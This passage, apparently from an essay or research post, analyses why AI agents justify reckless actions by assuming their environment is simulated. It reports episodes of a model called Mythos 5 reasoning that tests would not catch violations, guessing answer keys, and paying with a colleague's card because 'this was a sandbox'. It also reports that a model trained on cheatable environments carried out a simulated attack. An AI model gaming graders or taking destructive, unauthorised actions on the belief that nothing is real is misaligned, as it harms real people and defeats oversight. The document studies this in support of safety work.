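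In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation, and in another 15.5% it guessed what the answer key contained. Only 0.5% depended on the idea that the situation wasn't real. These records suggest that the models more often justified violations by reasoning about the grader, which is closer to U_rew than to any view about simulated outcomes.

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified something reckless, dishonest or destructive by saying that the website or program it was using was fake. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and in some of those tasks a fault had removed the intended solution. In one episode, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because, it said, this was a sandbox anyway. It was right, so no real person lost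 any money, and an agent that cared only about real people could have done the same. The habit becomes dangerous when the agent might mistake a real website for a sandbox.

In the related tasks, the rate of such excuses in Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic also suggests that, because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

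Anthropic has also tried changing the training itself. It took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it further with additional tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned reward only for accepting that. Another model then scored the reasoning of the checkpoint, the new version and the released Mythos 5 in 12 test scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The median score was 6 for the checkpoint, 2 for the version trained with the additional tasks and 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had dropped early versions of such tasks from the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake.

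Flawed training tasks can do harm. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which it was possible to cheat, and the resulting model tried hard to get high scores, as reward-seeking models had in earlier experiments. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did.

### Agents that have known only simulators

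These models all learned what a simulation is from text, not from being in one. They also learned from text what a security exercise is, what year it should be and why one shouldn't harm strangers. The block arm has no such knowledge. If it damaged something in a workshop, it wouldn't justify the damage by supposing the workshop was fake, and nobody could correct it by adding a line to its record.

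The exercises also introduced the idea of a simulation to the models, because the instructions described one. The models had been through training meant to make them avoid harm, so they had a conflict to explain away in their reasoning. An agent without those instructions or that training might damage real things just as readily, and its reasoning might never mention whether they were real.

These cases are more informative about an agent that has the concept of a simulation and trains mostly in one, as language-model agents increasingly do. If an agent has acted only in simulators, its guess that its surroundings are simulated has always been right. If it ignores harm whenever it makes that guess, training won't correct the behavior, and the agent will make its first mistake when it is first used in a real setting.
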